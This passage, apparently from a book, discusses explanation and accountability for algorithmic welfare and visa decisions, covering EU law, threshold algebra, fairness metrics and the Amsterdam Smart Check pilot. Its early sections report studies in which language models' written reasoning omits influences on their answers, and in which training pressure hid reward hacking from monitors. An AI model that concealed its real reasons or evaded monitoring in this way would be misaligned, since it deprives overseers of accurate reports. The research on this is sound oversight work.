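Language models can produce explanations in sentences, and many generate written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. But this reasoning is itself an output of the model and, as noted earlier, need not match the process that produced the answer.

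*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The answer may already be settled, so the reasoning only supplies a plausible justification. The extra text may let the model do further computation that the words do not describe. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

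#### Experiments with hints

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. They ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training had rewarded models for exploiting the hints, they mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long explanations were no more trustworthy than short ones.

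Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and more than 41,000 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning included between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had influenced the answers. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with its user. A minister who lets a chatbot know which policy she favours may therefore get an argument for it that appears independent of her view.

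By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An official who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments. The exact percentages are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same cases produced results up to 12.9 points apart.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tests models on tasks such as rating job applicants, grading essays and assessing how urgently patients need care. These tasks are closer to judging a benefit claim than multiple-choice questions with planted hints are. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the grader's boss had written the essay, changed the ratings, often without being mentioned in the reasoning. Telling the models to concentrate on the relevant criteria made the influence harder to detect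 but did not remove it. A benefits office that added such an instruction in good faith could therefore get more respectable reasons for the same biased ratings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding biases of this kind and applies it to loans, hiring and university admissions.

#### What happens when developers penalise the text

Google's experience suggests that training a model not to write objectionable reasoning can backfire. The company released a safety report alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes from that report. In a small training run that was not part of any product, the developers found that the training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the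 solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

If cheating rose as much as the signs of it did, every 100 instances at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change. An agency that penalised its system for writing that a claimant had a foreign name might likewise stop the system from mentioning the name without stopping it from discriminating.

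Newer models may make the problem worse. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google also found Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor, although it considered the model's reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman still regard reading a model's reasoning as one of the most valuable ways to oversee it. They also cite a study of 18 leading models in which Mayne and colleagues argue that models' explanations help to predict what the models will do.

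Both findings can be true, because written reasoning is more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the text mentions a claimant's foreign name as a risk, she has good grounds to contest the result. But if it mentions only her bank deposit, the office still has to test whether the name made a difference, for example by changing it and running the system again. The model's advice on how to get a better result also has to be tested, because it is only a prediction.

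### What the law lets people ask for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment indicated that she might not be able to pay.

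The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it has to give that information to the court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

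The ruling is an improvement for people who would otherwise receive only a score. But the court's suggestion is a counterfactual, so it has the weakness described above. The benefits office could tell the woman about her address and not about her deposit, and she could not know there was another answer. A claimant would do better to ask about particular facts, such as her nationality, than to accept whichever example the office offers.

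This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, though the court has read that condition broadly. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a public body or company bases on a high-risk system's output, even when an official signs them. The person affected may ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This addresses part of the difficulty that Huang and Grote set aside, because the office has to explain how it used the score. However, the article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Courts may also not interpret it for some time, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

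Some national laws are more specific. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and saying that the applicant missed the required score is not enough. Since 2016, French law has let people ask an authority how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted the factors in their case. The law also covers algorithms that only assist an official. This requirement works well for a points system but less well for a model like Rotterdam's, in which no fact has a single weight.

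### Better reasons or simpler models?

None of these rights requires an office to give the caseworker a system that provides reasons she can dispute. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that she needs one, because closing a responsibility gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision. In their view, she can't be responsible without knowing enough, so she needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and an explanation in terms of reasons is especially suitable.

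The argument is most persuasive when the official and the system disagree. Suppose the caseworker sees nothing wrong with the woman's claim but the model gives it a score of 0.32. The score does not show whether the model detected something the caseworker missed. If the system also gives "possible undeclared income of €900" as a reason, the caseworker can check it against the sister's letter, reject it, and defend her decision to her manager.

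The difficulty is making sure that the stated reason reflects how the system produced its output. A scoring model calculates with facts without judging whether any of them is a good reason. Someone has to build another program to turn the calculation into reasons, and the experiments with hints show that a fluent text can easily leave out what mattered. A plausible reason may even make things worse, as when the doctors in Pakistan accepted mistaken advice from ChatGPT.

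The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for important decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also denied that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful facts such as those in a benefit claim.

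A readable model is easy to write for the three facts in the table. It gives three points for a large deposit, two for a recent move and one for variable hours, and flags anyone with at least five. It makes the same decision as the opaque model for all eight combinations. The caseworker can see that the woman has six points, that she would have three without the deposit, and that regular hours alone would not have helped her. Real claims involve many more facts, and a simple model may serve people in unusual circumstances badly, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn. But an office ought to try a simple model before it pays for explanations of a more complicated one.

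Officials can read a rule without having a reason for it. The points card shows that a recent move counts against the woman, but not why it should. South Africa's rule about bank deposits was also easy to read. Still, a readable model has an advantage, because officials can write down their reason for each line and other people can object to it. With an opaque model, they first have to find out what the lines are. Rudin's approach is therefore the better starting point for scoring claims, and officials can supply the reasons that Baum and colleagues want.

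A language model cannot be reduced to a points card, but an office that uses such a model can check its explanations against the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) tried this with 50 appeals from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the programme's rules, the agency's explanation and the facts of each case into formal logic. A second program then tested whether they were consistent and, if not, identified the rule that caused the conflict.

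This method found breaches of the law in explanations that looked reasonable and complete to human readers. If an explanation fails the test, it does not justify the decision, although the decision may still be right for another reason. One weakness is that a language model translates the law, so somebody has to check the translation. But the effort goes into checking the letter that the claimant receives and can appeal against, whatever system helped to produce it.

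Even a legally sound letter depends on facts that no explanation of the model can establish. If the office writes that the €900 was undeclared income and cites the correct rule, the decision is still wrong if that claim about the money is false, so the caseworker has to ask the woman. Explanations made no difference to decisions in the Dutch police experiment described earlier, so an office also has to test whether its own staff catch more errors with them than without them.

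## Can people judge a system's standards without seeing its reasoning?

A citizen who could never follow 500 decision trees can still have a view on what a benefits office should look for and how many people with correct claims it may trouble. Choices like these make up a system's standard, which is in effect its definition of a good output. People make most of these choices before training starts or when they set the threshold, so an office can usually describe them even if nobody can trace how the system produced any given score.

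This suggests that people could judge an opaque system without seeing its reasoning. An office would describe the system's standard in terms the public can understand, without endorsing it and as one possible standard among others, so that people can judge it before adopting it. This can be called critical representation of standards. It concerns the system as a whole, so a claimant whose payment stops would still need a finding about her own case.

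### From finding a standard to deciding on it

The office first has to find the standard, which has five parts.

| Part of the standard | In the benefits office | What people can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether a claim contains an error | Why count errors and not euros? |
| Labels | The results of earlier checks | Did staff count a missing signature as an error? |
| Permitted inputs | Income, deposits, working hours, time at the address | Should a recent move count against anyone? |
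| Penalised errors | Needless reviews and missed errors | How much worse is one than the other? |
| Threshold | A score of 0.20 | Is a one-in-five chance enough to open a file? |

The target deserves the most attention. When officials write rules by hand, they argue about how much each criterion should count. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that in machine learning the data determine the weights, so the argument shifts largely to the choice of target. In its best-known example, an American healthcare system wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and the developers used the cost of past care as the target. Black patients had cost less to treat than equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit.

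The textbook adds that this may not have been a mistake, since the healthcare system may have wanted to reduce costs. Developers can replace a poor measure of need, but if the organisation cared only about costs, a better measure won't help, and people have to challenge the goal itself.

Next, the office describes these choices in words a claimant would use. It might write, "We open a file when we think a claim has at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The system learned what a wrong claim looks like from our staff's past decisions." The second sentence matters because it leaves open whether those decisions were right. The phrase "a claim that resembles ones our staff marked as wrong" does the same, whereas "high-risk claimant" sounds like a fact about a person.

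People can then compare the standard with what the law requires and what they think is fair. Finally, whoever has the authority to decide adopts, amends or rejects the standard.

### The priorities behind a threshold

The threshold looks like the most technical part of the standard, but a little algebra turns it into a question anyone can answer. Let F be the cost of a needless review and M the cost of missing a wrong claim. Suppose the model gives a claim a probability p of being wrong. If the office reviews the claim, the review is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the office leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is pM. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

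(1 − p)F < pM

F < p(F + M)

p > F/(F + M)

The threshold with the lowest expected cost is therefore t = F/(F + M), which rearranges to M/F = (1 − t)/t. For a threshold of 0.2, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so an office that flags claims at 0.2 acts as if a missed error were four times as bad as a needless review.

Suppose the office publishes its own threshold beside two others.

| Threshold | How bad a miss is, compared with a needless review | Needless reviews | Wrong claims found | Wrong claims missed |
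|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 times as bad | 1,560 | 440 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 4 times as bad | 700 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.33 | Twice as bad | 175 | 125 | 375 |

The office defends its threshold of 0.20 by saying that a needless review costs it €100 in staff time and that a missed error costs €400 on average. A claimants' association replies that each needless review also takes five hours of a claimant's time, which it values at another €100. That raises the cost of a needless review to €200 and the threshold to 200/(200 + 400), or one third. A taxpayers' group objects that errors continue month after month, so a missed error really costs €900. If a needless review costs €100, the threshold then falls to 100/(100 + 900), or 0.10. The three groups disagree about which costs to count, but they can all see how each answer changes the threshold, although none of them knows how the model calculates a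 probability.

The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the claims scoring 0.2 are wrong. If only 10% are, the office is opening reviews at a 10% probability of error and acting as if a missed error were nine times as bad as a needless review, whatever standard it states publicly. It can check calibration by reviewing 400 claims that score close to 0.2. About 80 should be wrong, and 40 would be far too few to attribute to chance. The formula also assumes that reviews find the errors and that every needless review is equally harmful, which is false if some claimants lose an afternoon and others lose their homes.

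Some offices never choose a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a needless review. Rotterdam investigated the top tenth of its list, and the Dutch benefits agency checked as many applications as it had staff for. If the benefits office lost most of its reviewers and could handle only 300 files, its cut-off would rise to about one third. It would then be acting as if a miss were only twice as bad as a needless review, although nobody had changed their mind about either. To be honest with the public, the office would have to say that staffing sets the threshold.

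### More than one idea of fairness

Comparing standards is useful because a system can satisfy one reasonable standard and violate another. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that the fairness of a computational procedure rests on a single formal criterion. By this criterion, the procedure does not discriminate if its predictive values are the same for all demographic groups. In the benefits office, a flag, or the lack of one, would have to be equally reliable for claimants from every group.

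Suppose the office divides its 10,000 claims by age.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Wrong among flagged claims | 120 (30%) | 180 (30%) |
| Wrong among the other claims | 40 (2.2%) | 160 (2.2%) |
| Correct claims that the model flagged | 280 of 2,040 (13.7%) | 420 of 7,460 (5.6%) |

The model is fair by Hinsch's criterion, because a flag is right 30% of the time in both groups. Yet a young person with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to face a needless review. This is because wrong claims are more common among the young, at about 7% compared with 4%. Hinsch separates procedural fairness from distributive justice, so he could reply that the table's last row raises a question of distribution. He may be right, but somebody still has to decide whether honest young people should bear the extra burden. They can do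 so from the table, without knowing how the model works.

### Who has argued for this?

The 2026 issue of *Analyse & Kritik* on AI and responsibility comes close to this idea, but the introduction by Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor does not describe any of its four articles as proposing it. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg 2026) comes closest. Buddeberg extends the shared duty to discuss AI, mentioned earlier, to the norms by which people judge it. These norms usually stay implicit until a doubt or a new situation makes people think about them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is meant both to protect fundamental rights and to promote innovation, and she notes that someone has to weigh these different standards against each other.

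Buddeberg also argues that if nobody can understand how an AI system reached its conclusion, the person overseeing it can at best explain the intentions behind its use. This is slightly too pessimistic, because an office can also report how often the system is wrong and for whom. But it supports the main point that people can discuss a system's purposes without being able to follow its reasoning.

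She does not explain how to find a particular system's standard, so the procedure described here is a reconstruction from several sources. The textbook shows where the standard lies, Buddeberg argues for examining it together, and the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues for judging it by political standards.

### Pamuk's system-level justifications

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks what citizens can do with different kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the decision, can help her get a better result, but it may also give the state more power over her. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents can hardly refuse, and they cannot question the advice. Technical transparency leaves most citizens dependent on experts to interpret what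 an agency publishes, and these experts often work for the companies that build the systems.

Even an explanation that people understand may not help them judge a decision. If a parent learns that her postcode raised her risk score, she knows what happened but not why it was appropriate. Pamuk therefore distinguishes five things that officials could justify:

1. Why a particular person received a particular decision.
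2. Why the decision rule is justified.
3. Why the system optimises one measure and not another.
4. How developers trained it to do this, and how well it does it.
5. How the system affects relations between people and distributes benefits and burdens.

Counterfactuals and transparency deal mainly with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three and calls the result a system-level justification, which covers the data, staff and outcomes as well as the algorithm. The officials who buy and use the system owe the public this justification, though the system's designers may also have to defend some of their choices.

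Pamuk thinks existing law alone can justify a system when an agency only applies established rules, but a learning system creates new ones. It gives new significance to facts such as a person's recent move, and so produces new winners and losers, much as a budget does. The standards for judging it should therefore come from politics. Officials may appeal to values that most citizens share or only to those of their own party, as they would when defending a tax reform, and the public may reject their reasons.

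This separates Pamuk from Binns and Lazar. She objects that Binns's standard of reasons nobody could reasonably reject gives citizens justifications but little say in them. She thinks Lazar's requirements of proper authority and consistent rules are too close to a legal checklist.

#### Grades without exams

The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Instead, it used an algorithm to assign A-level grades based on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

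Telling individual students how to improve their ranking would have been useless. It helped the public to learn that the government wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, and how these aims had affected different types of schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm had broken no law. The public judged it by a political standard and condemned it because the education system once again seemed to favour private schools.

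As Pamuk acknowledges, this system did not use machine learning. People had written its rule, so officials could explain exactly why it penalised certain schools. An agency using an opaque model may know the model's aim and results but not what connects them. The case shows that people can judge a standard without studying the calculations, but not that an agency can always state a learned system's standard accurately.

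#### Visas and child welfare

A harder case is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. A list of the phrases that most influence the tool's results would be hard to interpret, and students might mostly use it to learn what not to write. Pamuk would ask how the developers defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose posts they used as examples, and how students from different countries fare. She would also ask about the ratio of F to M, which here means how the government weighs wrongly revoking a visa, and so disrupting a student's education, against overlooking a terrorist sympathiser.

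Allegheny County, by contrast, has been unusually open about its child welfare tool. It published much of its data and methods and paid for outside evaluations. Pamuk complains that county officials never publicly justified their trade-offs to the families most affected. This criticism is fair, but the case also raises a problem for her. Citizens cannot judge how a system distributes burdens until someone has measured the distribution, and even with Allegheny's openness, researchers still disagree about the measurements and about whether the tool is biased. The public still depends on experts under system-level justification, though less than before because it requires less from them.

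### Absorbing the standard or refusing the machine

People may adopt a standard without noticing if there has been no public decision about it. A Boston Review (2024) review of Josh Simons's book *Algorithms for the People* reports that the writer Virginia Eubanks fears the Allegheny tool will end up training the caseworkers it was meant to support. Staff can override the tool, but the county records and reviews each override. A new employee in such an office might learn what a dangerous family looks like partly from the tool's scores, and after a few years might see no difference between her own judgement and the system's.

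People who have lived with a standard for decades may also come to regard it as normal. Pamuk points out that people who follow a system's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, gives an older example of norms shaping the people they apply to, in which social security law helped to standardise the working lives and pensions of white male breadwinners.

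These effects are plausible but have not been measured, and the Allegheny workers who resisted faulty scores show that caseworkers need not absorb a model's standard. An office could check whether they are doing so by asking them each year to assess some files without seeing the score. If their assessments move steadily closer to the model's, with no sign that they are finding more errors, they have probably adopted its standard.

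Rejecting an opaque system avoids this danger but leaves the existing system's standards in place. Boston Review argues that keeping an old system is as political a choice as adopting a new one. Simons imagines an empathetic caseworker who knows the area, but the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts describes a human child welfare system that terrorises poor families. The review also credits Simons with observing that designing an algorithm often exposes disagreements about goals that an institution had ignored.

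The threshold formula shows that choosing claims without the model also reflects priorities. If an office rejects the model and reviews 1,000 claims at random, each file it opens has a 5% chance of containing an error. If the office is only trying to find errors, it is acting as if a missed error were at least 19 times as bad as a needless review (0.95/0.05). It may have other reasons, such as spreading the burden equally, but then it should state them.

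Still, people can reasonably reject some systems before anyone calculates a threshold. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* holds that whether an institution should do something at all comes before how fairly it does it. Someone who believes that a state should not punish foreign students for their political opinions doesn't need to compare error rates, because she already finds the system's purpose unacceptable, and the purpose is part of the standard.

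### Does criticism have an outside to stand on?

Stamboliev proposes a "postcritical AI literacy", taking the term from the literary scholar Rita Felski. She still wants people to criticise. She also wants to step aside from the experts who explain algorithms, without treating her own view as superior to theirs, and ask who has the power to use a system and to object to it. For public services, she thinks citizens need a basic understanding of a system's design, purpose and effects before it is in use, because objecting afterwards is much harder.

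Her best example is an Austrian algorithm for recommending training and jobs to unemployed people. Early tests showed that it disadvantaged women and people over 50. Journalists, campaigners and researchers protested, and the authorities never used it. She believes that a public debate or a test run judged by citizens could also have stopped the Dutch childcare model much earlier. She may be right, but the deputy ombudsman questioned the model's use of nationality in 2013 and accepted the agency's explanation. Citizens might have needed to see the model's effects, as the Austrians did, before they could reject a reassuring account of its design.

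Critics who step back from a system still judge it from some position. If algorithms already influence what people read, how offices describe them and what they regard as normal, it is not obvious where an independent standard could come from. The title of Tobias Matzner's 2024 chapter in *Philosophische Digitalisierungsforschung* (edited by Adolphi, Alpsancar and colleagues) refers to this problem: *Algorithmenkritik und die Suche nach dem »Außen«* ("Criticism of algorithms and the search for the 'outside'"). In the article *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* ("Why ethics standards are not everything", 2021), the sociologist Bianca Prietl contends that current criticism of digitalisation helps to preserve existing power.

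Critical representation needs at least one standard that the system did not supply, but it does not require a viewpoint free of all influence. The law can provide such a standard, as can another country's practice or the experience of a claimant who lost her rent money. Comparing the system's standard with another can help people notice assumptions they had taken for granted. Each alternative has its own history and blind spots, so people should be able to criticise it too.

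The more immediate danger is that an office will decide which objections count. Simons warns, according to Boston Review, that algorithms force people to put their reasons in technical and quantitative terms. The threshold formula has this effect, because citizens who choose between four to one and two to one must also accept that the office should score claimants. Someone who thinks that no one should lose a payment during a review, however many errors the office would find, is not proposing a different ratio. Someone else may suggest clearer forms and more reminders, which could prevent errors without ranking anybody. An office that leaves no room for such answers is asking the public to adjust its standard rather than judge it.

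### When the system has learned a different standard

An office can describe its system's standard honestly and still be wrong. People choose the target, but the system learns from labels and inputs that may measure something else. A police force that wants to predict crime usually has records only of arrests, which also reflect where officers patrol and whom they choose to stop. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of software that imitates teachers' marks for essays. It may learn to reward sophisticated vocabulary, because good essays often contain it. A student could then score well with an illogical essay full of long words, even though the declared standard is good writing.

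Suppose auditors recheck the 300 flagged claims that the benefits office's staff marked as wrong, and find that in 90 of them a document was merely late. By the declared standard, the model has found only 210 wrong claims, and 790 of the 1,000 reviews were needless. The model is partly flagging late paperwork. The office must either say so publicly or correct its labels and retrain the model.

Outsiders should therefore treat the declared standard as a hypothesis. To test it, they need the system's outputs for many cases, a sample of files with reliable labels, and permission to change one fact at a time and run the system again. Explanation techniques can suggest which facts to change first. Outsiders can do all this without following the system's reasoning, but they need much more access than a leaflet provides.

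Such tests find only what people look for, and they can miss facts that matter only in combination. Passing a test is evidence that the public description is roughly accurate, and the evidence gets stronger as more people with different suspicions run their own tests.

The difficulty is greatest for language models. An office that asks one to summarise claims writes only an instruction, such as "mention everything relevant", without choosing a target or a threshold. What the model treats as relevant depends on training that the office did not control, so publishing the instruction reveals little about how the model applies it. People would have to infer the standard from the results, for instance by giving the model pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name. They could then judge particular tendencies, but hardly the standard as a whole.

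### When the standard changes after people have judged it

A system that keeps learning creates a further problem, because people may end up living under a different standard from the one they approved. Günther discusses the "micro-directive", which the legal scholars Casey and Niblett described in 2017. A legislature sets a general goal such as safe traffic, and an AI system turns it into a command for each driver. For example, a driver with twelve years of experience might face a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The limit changes with the conditions while the statute stays the same, so citizens can debate the goal without ever discussing the rule they have to obey.

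The same can happen less dramatically in the benefits office. The public may accept a threshold of 0.20 in January, then find in June that different people are above it after the office has retrained its model.

The office can detect this by keeping a fixed set of old claims and running every new version on them. Suppose the January and June versions each flag 100 of 1,000 such claims, but 35 of the claims flagged in January are no longer flagged in June, and 35 others are newly flagged, 28 of them from people with variable working hours. The office would find this change only by comparing individual claims, because the totals are the same. Caputo's trigger for major updates is meant for this kind of change, and the office should take the change back to the people who approved the old standard.

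Old claims become less typical as working lives and benefit rules change, so the office also needs a recent sample. It must recheck the calibration too, because an unchanged model can start to give misleading probabilities when the population changes.

These checks work for a model that the office updates a few times a year, but not for one that changes after every case, because its standard may be different by the time anyone has described it. People can then judge only the limits on how it may change. For example, they might decide which outcomes it may learn from, forbid it ever to use nationality, and require it to stop if it flags more than 10% of the correct claims from any age group. Such limits may be enough for a system that forecasts next month's claims. If the system selects people for investigation, the office can simply stop the learning between reviews, so that the public has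 a fixed standard to judge.

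## Does public criticism of a system's standards restore accountability?

Public criticism of a system's standards supplies only some parts of accountability, which Bovens sees as a relationship with a forum that can demand an answer and act on it. For example, a benefits office can publish its threshold, hear from claimants that a needless review takes them five hours, and change nothing, without anyone holding it to account.

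### What criticism supplies and what it lacks

| Part of the definition | What public criticism contributes | What someone still needs power to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | It identifies choices that somebody must have made, such as the threshold | Find out who made them |
| Forum | It brings together people who care about the answer | Act as a body that the office cannot ignore |
| Duty to explain and justify | It demands reasons | Oblige the office to give them |
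| Questioning | It suggests better questions | Obtain the figures needed to check the answers |
| Judgement | It offers standards to judge by | Give a verdict that the office has to recognise |
| Consequences | It can cause embarrassment | Block the system, fine the office or compensate claimants |

Bovens distinguishes consultation, which takes place before a decision, from accountability, in which an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards. By this test, critical representation is mostly consultation, because people examine a standard before an office adopts it.

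The two are still connected, because once an office has stated a standard, a forum can hold the office to it. If the benefits office told parliament to expect 700 needless reviews in every 1,000 and the actual number is 850, a member of parliament can ask why without knowing anything about the model.

For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because it can have consequences. These can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. They can also come from someone other than the critic. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Critics without power can therefore work through a forum that has some, and officials who expect a hostile hearing may change their plans beforehand.

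Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An office that answers questions willingly has the virtue, but claimants still need the mechanism in case the office stops answering.

### What Canadian visa applicants could do with an impact assessment

Canada's immigration department uses a learned model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what the government published about this model with what applicants wrote online.

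The department had published an impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The score from the answers placed the system at the second of four levels, "moderate" impact. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

Readers of the assessment learn that the system sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but cannot refuse anyone. Officers make every refusal without seeing the system's analysis. The department states that it tests for bias and logs the cases in which officers override the system, but it has not published many of the supporting documents. The peer reviewers added that the model is a decision tree and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

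The assessment contains little about which facts the model uses, how it distinguishes simple applications from complex ones, or how the sorting affects the outcome. The department had therefore published the system's purpose and safeguards but left out most of its standard.

To study the applicants, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, about 5% of the total. In these posts, people tried to work out the rules from one another's cases. One person described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and had declared C$1,500 for it. An officer refused the visa for insufficient finances, and the writer asked how much would have been enough. Others asked whether having an American visa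 would help, or compared waiting times after the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the documents and these experiences. The reviewers could follow the system's logic, but the applicants could not. Applicants believed that nationality and place of application affected their chances, while the documents described the procedure as uniform. The assessment also barely considered how waiting affected people. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but one woman feared that her parents would not get visas in time to support her when her baby was born.

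The study drew on Reddit users, who are not a representative sample of applicants, and nobody tested whether reading the assessment would have helped them. Much of their frustration was about refusals by officers, so they might have written similar posts without the model. Still, the assessment gave them no criterion to dispute. Most applicants also lack a political forum, because they live abroad and can't vote in Canada. Unless they have relatives there, members of parliament have little electoral reason to question the minister for them.

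### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a better test of public criticism because the city disclosed far more. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in the first screening of new welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the errors and save €2.4 million a year. The city had chosen a readable type of model, so its reasoning was not hidden from critics.

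#### Whom the city asked

The city consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also asked the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. City employees presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with its members twice more.

In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the members also objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the amount of personal data the city was processing and to its use of algorithms without democratic control. The developers used these objections to improve the model, removing age and several other variables.

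The city carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council was too emotional ever to support the idea. He may be right about the mood, but the members' complaint about proportionality was a reasoned argument, and removing variables did not answer it. The members could influence the model's design but not the decision to build it.

The elected city council had even less influence at this stage. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

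#### What the city counted as fair

The city had to define fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and these look different depending on the measure of fairness used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
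| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to foreigners, but according to the last row it was unfair to the Dutch, because its flags were more often wrong for them. The city chose the second measure because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally.

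The first model failed by that measure because it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers then weighted past cases in the training data differently by nationality, and most of this gap disappeared. But the gap in the last row widened, and the disadvantage grew for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

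Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction might also hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

The city had also run the same test on its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners. The reporters also found that the model flagged more people than the old process had and was no better at flagging the right ones.

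Openresearch.Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, which had the city's aggregate results, part of the difficulty in evaluating the model was that it had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

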